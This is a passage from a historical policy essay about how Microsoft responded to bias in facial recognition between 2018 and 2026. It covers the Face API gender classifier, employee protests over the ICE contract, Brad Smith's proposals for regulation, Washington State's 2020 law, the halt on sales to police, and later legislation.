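Shum returned to bias in a talk in late 2019, shortly before he left Microsoft. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published it in January 2020 in *Explaining AI* (Shum, 2020). His examples came from language, and he did not discuss the Face API. In one, Microsoft researchers had trained a system to predict which of 27 occupations a person had from a short biography. The system classified a philanthropist as a teacher. When the researchers changed only "she" to "he" and "her" to "his", it classified the same person as an attorney.

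To explain this, Shum used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words with related uses lie close together. The directions between points also carry meaning, so the step from "she" to "he" resembles the step from "sister" to "brother". In an embedding built from Google's data, the same step led from "nurse" to "doctor" and from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". Shum told the audience that this had "nothing to do with us but everything to do with the data".

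This is a partly fair account of the Face API. The API's training data probably did contain too few darker-skinned women, and Microsoft could add more. But Microsoft had also chosen that data and sold the product without publishing its accuracy for each group.

Wallach had already described a harder case in the June 2018 announcement. She said that a system that learns from decisions made in a biased society "will necessarily reproduce its biases", and Kamar agreed that this could happen even when the data was complete. The announcement used the example of an image search for "CEO", as Shum had in China six months earlier. Fewer than 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, so a page of men could be an accurate sample, and Microsoft's engineers admitted that they did not yet know what the page should show.

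The word embedding had this second kind of problem. More text of the same sort would only have strengthened the system's link between "nurse" and "she". The remedy Shum showed altered the model by flattening the dimension that separated "he" words from "she" words, so that "brilliant" would apply equally to both. Somebody first had to decide which words should lose their gender association and which, like "sister", should keep it.

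## From correcting the product to asking for a law, 2018 to 2026

Microsoft announced the improved gender classifier on 26 June 2018. A week earlier, some of its employees had asked the company to stop working for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that enforces immigration law inside the country. The US government was then separating migrant children from their parents at the southern border. The employees objected to the customer, and making the product more accurate did not address that. Within three weeks of the announcement, Brad Smith was asking Congress to regulate facial recognition.

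### The ICE contract

The protest started with a marketing post, Microsoft's *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government* (2018), published on 24 January. It reported that ICE had cleared Microsoft's government cloud to hold the agency's most sensitive unclassified data, and that ICE staff could use the cloud to "accelerate facial recognition and identification". The post spread on social media in June, and on 19 June employees sent Nadella an open letter, which Gizmodo published in full in *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. They wanted Microsoft to cancel its $19.4 million contract with ICE, refuse clients that violated international human rights law, and open its government contracts to review. More than 100 people signed the letter, according to Bach's *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation But Isn’t Ending Microsoft’s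 ICE Contract* (2018).

Nadella replied the same evening that the contract covered email, calendars, messaging and document management, and that Microsoft had no project connected with separating families. He called the separations "abhorrent" but kept the contract. Jason Zander, the vice president in charge of Azure, told employees that Microsoft was "not doing anything with AI, Cognitive Services, or facial recognition" for ICE, a denial that covered the Face API.

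The January post and the executives' denials can both be true, since the post described what ICE could do with the cloud and the denials were about what it was doing. But a cloud customer can add services later or run another company's face recognition software on the servers it rents. Smith admitted in July that Microsoft found it harder to control customers' use of other companies' software.

### Why better accuracy worried some critics

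News of the improved classifier got a mixed reception. Alondra Nelson, a professor at Columbia University, warned against confusing "'inclusion' in more 'diverse' surveillance systems" with justice, according to a Washington Post extract in MIT Media Lab's *Facial recognition technology is finally more accurate in identifying people of color*.

Her point depends on there being two kinds of harm. A wrong match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. A correct match can also do harm if nobody should have been looking, as when a government identifies everyone at a political rally. Better software makes the first harm less likely but the second easier to inflict. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) gave the example of a system that IBM and the New York police had developed to search camera footage for people by ethnicity. Making that system equally accurate for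 every ethnicity would not resolve the objection to using it.

Where an organisation installs the software also affects who is harmed. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not white. The Federation of American Scientists attributed some of the resulting harm to that decision, along with poor photographs and poorly trained staff. Even if the software had made errors at the same rate for everyone, people in those neighbourhoods would have experienced more of them.

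This objection shows that no correction to the Face API could settle who should be allowed to use it and for what. Microsoft still had reason to fix the errors, because agencies buy imperfect systems and the mistakes harm the people whom the software serves worst.

### Smith's case for regulation

Smith took up that question on 13 July 2018 in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology*. He began by noting that the technology has good and bad uses. It might find a missing child walking down a street, or let a blind person know who has just entered the room. It might also let a government follow someone's movements for a month. Choosing between such uses means weighing public safety against freedom, and Smith thought elected representatives should do that. Some employees and campaigners wanted technology companies to restrain governments by refusing to sell to them. Smith replied that the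 reverse was more sensible, with an elected government setting the rules for companies.

He also had a practical reason for wanting a law. If one company refused to sell to a government, a competitor could sell to it instead, so only a law could bind every seller. He answered readers who found it odd for a company to request regulation of its own product by pointing to the car industry, which resisted safety rules for decades before seat belts and air bags won broad support. He argued that customers trust a product more when clear rules apply to it.

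These are good reasons for a law, but a company still has to decide what to do until there is one. It can ask for legislation and withhold its product in the meantime. Smith chose a middle course in 2018, writing that Microsoft was moving more slowly with facial recognition contracts, partly on the Aether Committee's advice, and had turned down some customers where it saw greater risks to human rights.

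He did not yet propose the contents of a law. He asked Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission of experts and suggested eight questions for legislators:

- Should human oversight limit police use, including the use of a match as evidence of guilt?
- Should civilians oversee its use in national security?
- How can the law prevent racial profiling and still permit beneficial uses?
- Should there be a minimum level of accuracy?
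- Should shops have to post a notice that they use it?
- When should companies need consent before they collect people's images?
- Should people have a right to know which photos an organisation has stored under their names?
- What legal rights should a misidentified person have?

All eight questions concern the conditions of use, not whether police should have the technology at all, which was the issue civil liberties groups most wanted to discuss.

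Smith acknowledged that several products on the market had worked better for white men than for white women, and better for people with lighter complexions, but he did not name Microsoft's among them. He said the company's researchers and developers were working to reduce bias and that this was a priority for the Aether Committee. He also accepted the critics' main point, writing that the issues went "well beyond questions of bias" and would remain even if the software treated everyone fairly.

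### The proposals of December 2018

Smith moved from asking questions to making proposals on 6 December 2018, in a speech in Washington, D.C., and an accompanying post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*. Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018) is the transcript of the speech. Smith wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019. Without them, he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between social responsibility and sales.

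Smith's main proposal on bias would have made audits like Gender Shades easier. Companies that sold facial recognition would have to explain its limits in plain terms and let outsiders test it for accuracy and unfair bias and publish the results. If the service ran over the internet, the company should offer an application programming interface for testing. Smith reasoned that buyers can't reward the fairer product if nobody can compare products. He complained that some market leaders had escaped academic tests because they did not make their technology available, and that some providers attacked the tests they did face.

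This rule would have required little change from Microsoft, because the Face API already had such an interface, which Buolamwini used to test it in 2017. The rule was still worth having, because her access had depended on the companies' commercial choices and a law would have given later auditors a right to it.

Smith also wanted trained people to review results before an organisation took decisions with serious consequences for someone. Police would need a court order to use facial recognition to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency. Shops would have to display a clear notice, and anyone who then walked in would count as having consented.

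The last idea was the weakest, because a notice on the door gives little choice to a shopper with only one pharmacy nearby. Whittaker and colleagues argued the same month that "mere public notice" was not enough and that communities should be able to reject the technology altogether. Smith acknowledged that European law already required more on consent, but he preferred to start with a small step in the United States and learn from it.

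Smith also dropped some of the questions from July. He now asked for tests but not for a minimum level of accuracy, so a company could publish a bad result and keep selling its software. He proposed no new legal remedy for people the software had misidentified.

### Six principles for facial recognition

In the same post, Smith announced six principles for Microsoft's own work on facial recognition: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. The company restated them on 17 December (Microsoft, 2018) and promised to put them into practice by the end of March 2019.

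The January 2018 fairness principle stated how AI systems should treat people. The new one committed Microsoft to "work to develop and deploy" facial recognition "in a manner that strives to treat all people fairly". It is more specific because it names a technology and makes Microsoft responsible, but weaker because a company can work and strive without succeeding. Neither principle sets a measurable limit.

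Two of the other principles were firmer. Microsoft promised that its terms of service would prohibit unlawful discrimination, and said it would not deploy facial recognition where it believed police surveillance would put democratic freedoms at risk. The second promise left that judgement to Microsoft, but gave it a stated reason to refuse a sale.

### What Shum said in March 2019

On 25 March 2019, a few days before the deadline for the principles, Harry Shum spoke about these problems at EmTech Digital, a conference in San Francisco. According to MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies must anticipate the looming risks as AI gets creative*, he acknowledged that the industry had failed to anticipate flaws in its technology. The magazine's first example was face recognition that worked badly on dark skin. "This is the point in the cycle", Shum said, "where we need to engineer responsibility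 into the very fabric of the technology."

He also gave a new detail about the correction, saying that Microsoft had added altered versions of photos to its databases, with a wider variety of skin colours, eyebrows and lighting. In June 2018 the company had spoken of collecting more data, and it may well have done both. Altering existing photos is quicker than finding new people to photograph. But in IBM's experiment, changing only the skin tone corrected few mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that recoloured photos would have been enough.

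Shum promised that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility checks that products must pass before release. Boyle reported the same promise in *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist*. Fourteen months earlier, Shum had said Microsoft was not there yet, and the phrase "one day very soon" shows that it still wasn't.

There is little evidence that Shum wanted a law. MIT Technology Review wrote that he "acknowledged that self-regulation won't be enough", but this is the reporter's paraphrase. In the remarks it quoted, he asked for cooperation between universities and industry and better consumer education. Asked a question at the same event, he said, "We absolutely will offer our technology to the U.S. government and the military", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI’s big challenge* (2019). Nadella had already said in Davos that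 January that self-regulation was not sufficient, according to Biometric Update's *Responsible use of facial biometrics in focus at World Economic Forum*, so Shum's reported view was also the company's.

Smith did not name Shum in either of his posts. Shum may have influenced them through the Aether Committee, for which he and Smith shared responsibility, but no public statement shows him joining the call for legislation. Kate Crawford, who worked in Shum's organisation at Microsoft Research, openly called for legislation as a co-author of the AI Now report, which recommended much stricter rules than Smith did.

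### The sale that Smith said Microsoft refused

On 16 April 2019, Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had recently turned down a California police agency's request for facial recognition. According to a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal (2019), the agency wanted the technology in its officers' cars and body cameras so that they could compare everyone they pulled over with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than others, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

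This was ten months after the June 2018 correction. The two statements are compatible, because Microsoft had corrected its gender classifier and the police wanted to match faces. Still, Smith's explanation suggests that Microsoft did not trust its matching software to treat drivers equally. Smith is the only source for the story. He did not name the agency, and a spokesman refused to identify it.

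Smith gave two other examples. Microsoft had declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free. It had agreed to supply an American prison, where it expected the use to be limited and to improve safety. A prison's small, known population limits false matches, but prisoners who object to the cameras cannot avoid them.

### Washington's law of 2020

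Smith's proposals had their first real test in Microsoft's home state of Washington, where legislators in 2019 could choose between a bill that Microsoft supported and a moratorium that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported. One version of the moratorium, *SHB 1654*, would have restricted government use of facial recognition until the attorney general certified independent tests of the five most common systems. The tests would have had to show "no statistically significant variation" in accuracy by race, skin tone, gender and other characteristics.

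This standard was measurable but very hard to meet. In a large enough test, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the moratorium might never have ended. According to Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, a Microsoft attorney told legislators that the ACLU's bill would block beneficial uses. Buolamwini had asked Smith in Davos that January whether he would support a moratorium on police use, and he had declined.

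Neither side got the law it wanted in 2019. The legislature passed a different bill, SB 6280, on 12 March 2020, and the governor signed it on 31 March. Senator Joe Nguyen, one of its sponsors, also worked for Microsoft. Smith called it the first law anywhere devoted to permitting facial recognition within limits in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, where he also cited Gender Shades as evidence that the risk of bias was real. The table compares the law with his proposals of December 2018.

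| Smith's proposal | Washington's law | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests for bias | Vendors to public agencies must allow independent tests | No fixed limit on the error gap |
| Human review of serious decisions | Agencies must provide it and train their staff | People may simply trust the computer |
| Court order to follow a person | Agencies need a warrant, a court order in certain cases, or an emergency, also for real-time identification | Searches of older pictures |
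| Notice in shops, with entry as consent | Agencies must announce their plans and consult the public | Use by shops and other companies |

The law went further on testing than Smith had proposed. If independent tests find "material unfair performance differences" between groups, *RCW 43.386.050* (Washington State Legislature, 2020) requires the vendor to develop and implement a plan to reduce them within 90 days. The testers must give the vendor enough information to reproduce the result. But the section does not define "material" or require anyone to run a test, so it depends on people like Buolamwini and Raji to test the systems.

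The ACLU of Washington opposed the law because it regulated facial recognition without first letting the affected communities decide whether they wanted the technology. The ACLU also objected that no regulator has to approve the accountability reports agencies must write, and that agencies face no penalty for breaking the rules. It criticized the law for letting agencies use facial recognition in decisions about housing, health care or even food, provided that a person reviews the outcome. It also objected that the governor had vetoed a task force with seats for community representatives.

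The ACLU's objection about enforcement is strong because the law gives individuals no right to sue, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. But its claim that agencies could watch whole crowds without restriction goes too far, since Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.080* restricts live identification as well as tracking. Police could still record a crowd and search the pictures later without the warrant that live identification requires.

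The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for essentially the opposite reasons. Smith expected complaints from both sides and presented the law as a start that legislators could improve. The ACLU thought it was the wrong place to start, because it is harder to reject a system once agencies have bought and installed it.

Shum had left by then. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that he would leave in early 2020, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, took over his responsibilities. The announcement did not connect his departure with facial recognition.

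### The halt on sales to US police

On 11 June 2020, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He spoke during the protests that followed the death of George Floyd, a Black man whom Minneapolis police had pinned to the ground. IBM had abandoned the business that week, and Amazon had announced a one-year pause on 10 June, according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology*.

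Smith said that Microsoft had no such sales at the time, so the company gave up only future business. It was nevertheless a change of policy, because Microsoft had not ruled out sales to police in December 2018, and a month later Smith had refused to back a moratorium. He still worried that if all the responsible companies withdrew, police would buy from less scrupulous ones.

Matt Cagle, an ACLU attorney, welcomed the companies' action "as little and as late as it may be". He wanted Microsoft to stop promoting state bills, including one in California, that in his view would legitimise and expand police use of facial recognition. Both sides now wanted legislation, but Smith wanted it to let police use the technology under rules, while Cagle wanted it to stop them from using it.

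Smith's promise also applied only to police departments in the United States. He did not mention federal agencies such as ICE or police forces abroad.

### The end of the gender classifier

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the Face API's gender classification and its estimates of age, emotion and several other attributes. It closed these features to new customers at once and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Customers who wanted to verify or identify people had to apply and explain their purpose, while basic face detection stayed open to everyone.

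Microsoft dropped gender classification, saying that people could misuse such predictions to stereotype others, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Raji and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2020. Inaccuracy is very unlikely to have been the reason, since the feature had made only a handful of mistakes in the tests of 2018 and 2019.

The case against emotion recognition was different. Microsoft acknowledged that experts do not agree on what an emotion is or whether a face reliably reveals it. Whittaker and colleagues had made a similar criticism in 2018. Their examples included the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, which had considered using a system based on Microsoft's tools to judge students' moods through a webcam.

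### Company policy and the law since then

Microsoft wrote the 2020 promise into the terms for its cloud services, which forbid the use of the services' facial recognition "by or for" a US police department. The ban would end if Congress passed a national law on police use of facial recognition, which it does not appear to have done. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, has cited the lack of federal rules as a reason for particular caution.

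The argument over ICE has also returned. Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples as reports question Microsoft's connection to mass surveillance* quotes a statement that Smith made in September 2025 in a dispute over Israel's defence ministry: "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." Asked whether this applied to US agencies, Microsoft said it did not comment on how specific customers used its technology, although in 2018 Nadella and Zander had listed what the ICE contract covered. Microsoft also said it did not believe ICE was engaged in mass surveillance.

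Some states have adopted parts of what Smith asked for. Washington's restriction on live identification was still in the state's code in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Washington § 43.386.080*. A 2024 Maryland law addresses the first of Smith's eight questions by barring police from treating a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. Illinois had already addressed consent in a 2008 law that requires companies to get permission before they collect biometric data.

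The European Union has gone further than Smith proposed on surveillance. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing an imminent attack. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The Act also sets later deadlines for makers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias and provide for human oversight. But it does not give outside researchers a general right to test commercial products. Smith proposed such testing in 2018, and Washington State requires companies that supply its public agencies to allow it.
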